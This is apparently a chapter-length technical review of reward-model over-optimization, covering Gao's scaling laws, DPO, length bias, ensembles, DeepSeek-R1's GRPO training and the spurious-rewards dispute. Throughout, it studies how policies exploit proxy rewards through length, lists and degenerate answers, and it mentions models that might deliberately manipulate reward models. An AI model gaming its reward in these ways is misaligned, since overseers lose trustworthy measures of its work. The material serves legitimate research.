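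They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, with the proxy as the scorer. This changes no weights, but it does change which answers come out, and its KL divergence from the original policy follows from n alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ten samples give a divergence of 1.4, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0.

One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes that let water through. The gold model gave this 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so its scores are not perfect either.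 The experiment measures how a proxy departs from its gold model, and Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Where the curves peak

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the gold score be 0 at the start. The researchers found that these formulas fit:

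$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Each method has its own a and b. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b − b log d for reinforcement learning. The numerical rows of this table use invented coefficients.

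| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| d where the gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| Invented coefficients | a = 1, b = 0.2 | a = 0.6, b = 0.2 |
| Peak in the example | d = 2.5, KL = 6.25 | d = 7.4, KL = 55 |
| Gold score there | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Gain gone in the example | d = 5, KL = 25 | d = 20, KL = 403 |

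In this example, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take around 200 billion samples, which nobody would draw in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can move the policy further from where it started.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They picked it from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, and it can't hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

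KL divergence also grows at very different rates in the two methods. Best-of-n stays close to the original policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and both the gains and the damage came at much higher divergences. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against divergence.

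### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fitted all proxy sizes, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. The height and position of the gold-score peak depend on b through an exponent, so a small change in b has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold score from about 1.5 to 3.0 and moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to about 400.

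More comparisons helped too, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-back comparisons are about equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. This seems to conflict with the Google results, but both can hold if held-back loss predicts how much a policy can gain but not which errors it will find.

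A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not find the reward model's errors faster. It gained less from training, but only because it started from a higher score. Two sizes are weak evidence, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

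Surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same gold-score curve, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run sooner. Stopping early is still useful, because a policy held near the peak of that curve has a higher gold score than one that goes past it. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

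Why does the gold score fall at all? Random error in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra proxy point then brings, on average, this many gold points:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so optimization is wasteful but never lowers the gold score. A fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues think it is mainly that the policy leaves the range of answers on which the proxy was accurate. For example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

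This suggests retraining the reward model as the policy changes. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of b·d·log k. Four stages would add about 2 points at the peak of the invented example. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it.

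### From the KL penalty to DPO

Since over-optimization seems to come from a policy searching for a reward model's mistakes, one might hope to avoid it by removing the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed it for a different reason, which was to make training simpler. Their method starts from the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty. For a single prompt x, the policy π should maximize

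$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model. Now define another policy by taking the starting model's probabilities, multiplying each by a factor that grows with the reward, and dividing by their total Z(x) so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

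Solving this for r and putting the result into the goal turns the goal into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the best policy for this reward and penalty.

Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the same equation also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

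$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. With the trained policy π<sub>θ</sub> in place of π*, the usual loss for training a reward model becomes a loss for training the policy:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log h(y_w)-\beta\log h(y_l)\big)$$

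Here y<sub>w</sub> is the better answer, y<sub>l</sub> is the worse one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The ratio h(y) = π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no value network and no new samples during training. It uses two networks, the policy and the frozen starting model, while PPO uses four. In the first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

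β log h(y) acts as an implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a judge picks the better answer. For an 88% chance, training would have to multiply the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by e<sup>20</sup>, or nearly 500 million. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so with a small β even an ordinary preference can pull the policy far from its starting point.

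Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noticed a slight drop in quality late in one of their runs, and asked whether it was over-optimization.

### The same curve without a reward model

A follow-up with the same lead author concluded that DPO does over-optimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit rewards. They ran each method with seven values of β so that the policies ended at different distances from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones, and its verdicts replaced the gold score.

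With all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The smallest model began to over-optimize almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair and stops widening it once it is large enough, which may explain why the win rate held up better with IPO.

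Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results show a rise and fall like the one in the gold-reward experiment, but they don't establish which of that experiment's two formulas describes DPO.

In the runs with the weakest constraints, quality was usually best after the first quarter of the data. The policy had seen no comparison twice by then, so memorizing repeated examples can't be why quality started to fall. Reward models are usually judged by how accurately they rank pairs, but this measure didn't help to find the peak. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries.

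The explanation is that the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each pair have changed relative to each other, and does not directly constrain any other answer. Suppose there are three possible answers, the starting model gives the first two equal probabilities, and the data contain one vote for each of these over the other. The loss is then at its minimum when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but also when they are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, where nearly all the probability has gone to an answer nobody judged. In a small simulated task, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data. The starting model limits this movement less than the derivation suggests, because the derivation covers all possible answers and the data cover only a tiny share of them.

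The two kinds of overfitting are therefore hard to separate in DPO. With PPO, a mistake in the reward model affects the policy only once the policy samples an answer that the reward model scores wrongly. In DPO the policy and the implicit reward are the same network, so a badly generalized preference shows up directly in the policy's output. DPO removes the search for reward model mistakes, but its comparisons still don't cover most possible answers.

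To test whether length explained the over-optimization, the researchers tried a version of DPO whose loss corrects for length. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimized, perhaps more than before, and at small divergences from the starting model it did worse than with ordinary DPO. Length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and in models kept close to the starting model. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest pattern in the data. The policies can evidently exploit features other than length, but GPT-4 was the only judge in the main experiments, and the 2023 DPO experiments had found that it could favor longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

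### How much of the gain is length

The evidence against length is stronger for PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers by votes on a technical forum, and RLCD pairs better and worse answers that a language model was instructed to write. They grouped outputs by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group.

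They also replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about content. If an answer has a length of ℓ tokens and the target is L, the reward is

$$1-\left|\frac{\ell}{L}-1\right|$$

The win rates below are against the supervised model that training started from. The last column gives the win rate for picking the longest of eight answers from that model, without any further training.

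| Comparisons | Reward gain at equal length | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and almost all of the rise in reward came with that growth. The estimate that 2% of the rise was independent of length is uncertain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap in length, and its share was still only 15%. The share for Stack may be high partly because the supervised model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

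The length formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three data sets. The judges were language models that imitate human preferences, and they may favor longer answers themselves. But if they had just picked the longer answer, the longest of eight should have won easily on WebGPT and RLCD, where those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's, and it didn't. Training on length must have changed something besides length, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty forced the policy to fill the extra space with sensible text. As with the constant reward in translation, a better result did not prove that the policy had learned from the content of its reward.

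The comparisons favor longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would be right 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this tendency. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. During training, the models stayed unsure about most pairs and became confident mainly where length suggested an answer, including many cases where the longer answer was the wrong choice.

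Repairs to PPO had limited success. With a stronger KL penalty or a rescaled reward, answers were shorter than with ordinary PPO but still longer than before training, and the reward was lower. Direct penalties on length often stopped the reward from rising. Changing the comparisons worked better on one data set, Stack. When the researchers balanced its comparisons so that longer answers were no more likely to win, the policy's answers became shorter than the supervised model's, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The same change left a correlation of 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length there. In a later GRPO experiment, training with a reward model also lengthened answers, to 710 words.

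### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up like Gao's with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

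They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalizes disagreement. Suppose one answer gets 1 point from every model, while another gets 4 points from one model and 0.5 from each of the rest. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.2 to 1, although four of the five models rate it lower. The first answer ranks higher by the lowest score, 1 to 0.5, and by the penalized mean, 1 to 0.22 with λ = 0.5.

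With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, neither of the two cautious rules led to over-optimization, even with the reversed labels, while the plain mean did. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Training several reward models also takes less compute than pre-training a larger one, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reached similar gold scores with one network that had three output layers.

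Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used real human preferences and were less optimistic. They found that ensembles helped, especially when the members came from different pre-training runs. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the win rate over the supervised model was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for five that shared their pre-training, and 90% for five that did not. But some faults appeared in every member, so the ensemble had them too. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with fewer numbers.

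Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula that accounts for both results. If J reward models have errors with variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can bring it below half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the shortfall in true reward shrinks with the square root of the ensemble's size if the members have no shared bias, and that shared bias limits the improvement.

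Penalizing disagreement doesn't solve this, because a shared error causes no disagreement. If all five models overrate lists by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if lists were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases can't be told apart from the scores alone. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as human judgements or a check of the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four models from different developers, which might be expected to share fewer errors, to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. One of the four was the policy itself, and the reward was the average of their verdicts. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. These problems have known answers, so an unreliable gold model can't explain the decline. The experiment used the plain mean, so it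 does not show how the cautious rules would have done.

### A KL budget that depends on the data

Gao and colleagues left open how far a policy can safely move for a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) answer this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* with a simple model of choosing among random candidates. For large N, the best of N independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s is about s√(2 log N) above the mean. A policy with a KL budget of K can do roughly as well as choosing among e<sup>K</sup> answers, so its gain is at most s√(2K).

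The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to any given prompt. Even a perfect method can't do better than choosing the best of those. Leaving out small terms, the gain in true reward is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

The researchers also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and reward model comes within a constant factor of this limit. A sensible KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks making the policy follow the reward model's errors without learning anything more from the comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the budget by only 2.3. If p were 0.01, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit on the gain by about 15%.

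To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in √M explained 80% and a line in M 57%, so returns diminish fast. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the predicted form. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better by a small but significant margin.

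Nobody knows p for a real data set, so the formula gives only the rate at which the budget should grow, not its size. The researchers also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training policies, and PPO needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain. A developer who uses PPO would still have to find the peak by experiment, with judgements that weren't used to train the reward model.

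## DeepSeek-R1: GRPO with checkable answers

Every attempt to repair a learned reward model left errors that a policy could exploit. In mathematics, a program can instead compare a final answer with the known one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 but still trained its main mathematics model on learned rewards. For R1, released in January 2025, it used such checks instead of reward models when training on reasoning questions.

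### The first GRPO model had learned rewards

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write step-by-step solutions. The model trained on roughly 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The questions had known answers, but the reward came from a neural network. The team used a rule to judge whether solutions had the correct answer, then trained reward models on those judgements.

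A network that estimates correctness can do two things that a program checking the answer can't. It gives graded scores, so GRPO can reinforce some correct solutions more than others. It can also score each step of a solution, which the paper calls process supervision. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalized scores of +1, +0.5 and −1, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −1. The good second step gets a negative advantage because a bad step followed it.

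In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring each step worked better than scoring only the whole solution. GRPO also beat a simpler method that trained the policy only on its own correct solutions. But GRPO both used graded scores and penalized wrong solutions, so this comparison doesn't show that the learned score was better than a plain check.

GRPO raised the larger model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The team then sampled several answers per question. After training, the most common answer was correct more often, but the chance that at least one answer was correct did not rise. They concluded that training had mostly made the model favor correct answers it could already produce. Choshen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about translation.

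### Why GRPO suits one score per answer

Dropping PPO's value network saves a lot of memory, because a network in training needs memory for its gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as its weights. With a rule-based reward there is no reward model either, so GRPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy for the KL penalty, or the policy alone if there is no penalty. The saving matters for R1 because it is based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But GRPO has to sample several answers to every question.

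The second argument is that a value network has to predict from a half-finished answer whether the final one will be right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that such predictions are unreliable because a model working through a long problem often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

PPO's usual formula for the advantage makes this a practical problem. Let Vₜ be the network's forecast just before token t, and let the only reward, R, arrive at the last token, T. The advantage of token t is

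$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_j=r_j+V_{j+1}-V_j$$

where r<sub>j</sub> is zero except at the last token, V after the last token is zero, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the forecasts in the middle cancel and the advantage is simply R − Vₜ. If λ is 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its value. The rest of the advantage comes from changes in the forecasts.

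DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but came close with λ at 1, where the value network only supplies a baseline, as the group average does in GRPO. GRPO's advantage is therefore mainly that it uses less compute and needs less tuning, not that it finds better policies.

PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty adds up over an answer and may discourage long ones. GRPO avoids this by keeping the penalty out of the reward. DeepSeek replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model move much further from its starting point over a long run.

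### R1-Zero and the rule-based reward

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero to see what reinforcement learning could do without worked examples. R1-Zero started from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, with no supervised training on instructions or solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues published the longer account in *Nature* in September 2025, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

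The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. Accuracy was checked by comparing the final answer with the reference answer in mathematics, and by running a set of tests in programming. The format reward went to answers that put the reasoning between the required markers. If each part is worth one point, a wrong answer in the right format gets one point and a correct answer in that format gets two. Once every answer in a group follows the format, the format point no longer affects the advantages.

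*DeepSeek-R1* does not use neural reward models here because the team had found that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them in response takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. This decision limited what the team could train on. They left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. They included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess earns the full accuracy reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

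At each step, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

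The answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and the team presents this as the model learning to reflect on its work. But "wait" became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, so some of the apparent reflection may have come from the higher limit.

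### The reward model returns for 400 steps

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward didn't discourage this, because the accuracy check covered only the result. To build R1, DeepSeek added supervised training before each of two stages of reinforcement learning, and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance, but the team kept it because people find the output easier to read.

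The second stage of reinforcement learning also covered requests with no checkable answer, such as writing and role-play. For these, DeepSeek trained two reward models. It trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer in each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the data so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. It trained the other model to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

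The team used the reward models only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps. It reports that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. One of its graphs shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. This matches the pattern in OpenAI's summarization work, except that here the loss appeared on a task with checkable answers. Balancing answer lengths evidently did not make the reward model safe to optimize for many steps.

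The table compares R1-Zero, the version of R1 just before the second reinforcement learning stage, and the final R1.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Before the second stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, rating | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The last two benchmarks measure open-ended answers, with a GPT-4 model as the judge. Scores on them improved the most in the second stage, but that isn't entirely independent evidence. The helpfulness reward had much in common with Arena-Hard, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the preferences behind it. Human votes give better support. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

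### Does GRPO reward long wrong answers?

Part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may be an artifact of the GRPO formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to two divisions in the formula. One divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. The other divides by the group's standard deviation, which favors very easy and very hard questions.

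Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 400 tokens while the other has 2,000. After the division by length, each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.0025 and each token of the long one −0.0005, so training discourages the long answer only a fifth as strongly per token. This favors longer answers when the policy can't solve a problem, even though the reward doesn't depend on length. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

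Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean. This raises a question, because a baseline should not depend on the answer being scored, and the group mean includes that answer. But a little algebra shows that

$$r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

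The left side uses only the other answers as its baseline, so it is unbiased. The group-mean version differs by a constant factor, 16/15 for a group of 16, which affects just the step size.

They tested both versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising quickly, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward leveled off. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. The bias evidently wastes tokens, but this experiment gives little reason to think it makes models less accurate. The same division by length appeared in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, some of them older than GRPO, so switching to PPO would not necessarily avoid the bias.

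*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same length bias and traces much of it to training on incorrect answers. The main counterargument is that the bias has little effect in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so the push towards short correct answers largely offsets the push towards long incorrect ones. It finds that the bias has a stronger effect in GSPO, a later variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares training on correct and incorrect answers, repeated its experiments with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same trends.

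It is hard to determine how much of R1-Zero's growth in answer length came from this bias. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and doesn't divide by length, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also argues that high accuracy shortens answers. If so, the bias should have weakened or reversed as R1-Zero improved, but its answers kept growing. The bias is probably a better explanation for some of the length in open-source copies of R1-Zero than for the length of the original's answers.

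Liu and colleagues also found that the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used them more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. The phrases are therefore weak evidence that the model learned a new way to reason from reinforcement learning.

### Gains from random rewards

A more serious objection concerns the information the reward provides. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it scored 49.4% before this training.

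| An answer gets 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss, regardless of whether the answer was correct, produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Anyone who tested a new reward only on this model could therefore have mistaken a useless reward for a good one.

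Other model families mostly did not show the effect. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained significantly only with correct answers. Meta's Llama 3 models improved little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the advantage of correct answers was much clearer on AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in the model's training data. The other rewards changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

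In the translation experiments, a constant reward sharpened the model's probabilities. That can't happen in GRPO, because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero. Random rewards do produce advantages, but these are positive as often as negative, so one would expect their effects to cancel.

Clipping upsets that balance between upward and downward pushes. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.85 when the policy wrote the answer, and the clipping range is 20%. With a positive advantage, the upward push would stop at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits it. With a negative advantage, the downward push stops at 0.68. If the token's probability has fallen to 0.60, it can therefore still be pushed up but not down. For a token that started at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pulls back from either side roughly balance. Over many random updates, clipping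 thus tends to protect tokens that already had a high probability. Shao and colleagues give this as the explanation in their 2026 revision.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was to write Python code mid-solution and make up its output, because the model couldn't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers did this, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half the gain.

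Two experiments support this account. When the researchers made the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training, while Llama 3.1's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy, although accuracy in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. The effect should also depend on the clipping range. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so clipping would rarely have taken effect.

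### The contamination dispute

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen MATH-500 problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen models came out. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems, many probably with solutions.

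On this view, random rewards helped Qwen recall answers. The researchers accept that clipping favors likely tokens, but argue that on MATH-500 those tokens often belong to memorized solutions. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it outperformed the best of 16 answers from the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance.

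But their correct reward was not an exact match. The answers had many decimal places, so the policy would almost never have matched one exactly, and training became unstable. They instead gave partial credit for closeness. With a as the model's answer and b as the reference, the reward was

$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,1)-\tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},1\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the reference is 100, an answer of 100.5 gets about 0.75 and an answer of 99 gets about 0.5. The experiment shows that random rewards don't teach new arithmetic. It doesn't show that an exact-match reward would have done so, and it is a case where a similarity reward worked because closeness in value is a sensible measure of partial success.

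Part of the gain on MATH-500 also has a simpler cause, which is that the standard prompt template, the fixed text around a question, lowered the model's starting score. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 69.0% with the bare question. Training with random rewards brought the model to about 71%, so it did little more than make up for the template's effect. Training with correct answers brought it to 78.5%. The two papers used different test settings, but the comparison suggests that correct rewards added roughly 8 to 10 points beyond what the model could already do.

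Contamination doesn't explain everything, however. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, even though the model almost never wrote code. Its explanation is that such rewards work when a model is already well suited to the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a math problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The prompts contained no problem to remember, so the training probably strengthened general habits such as working step by step and giving the answer in the requested form.

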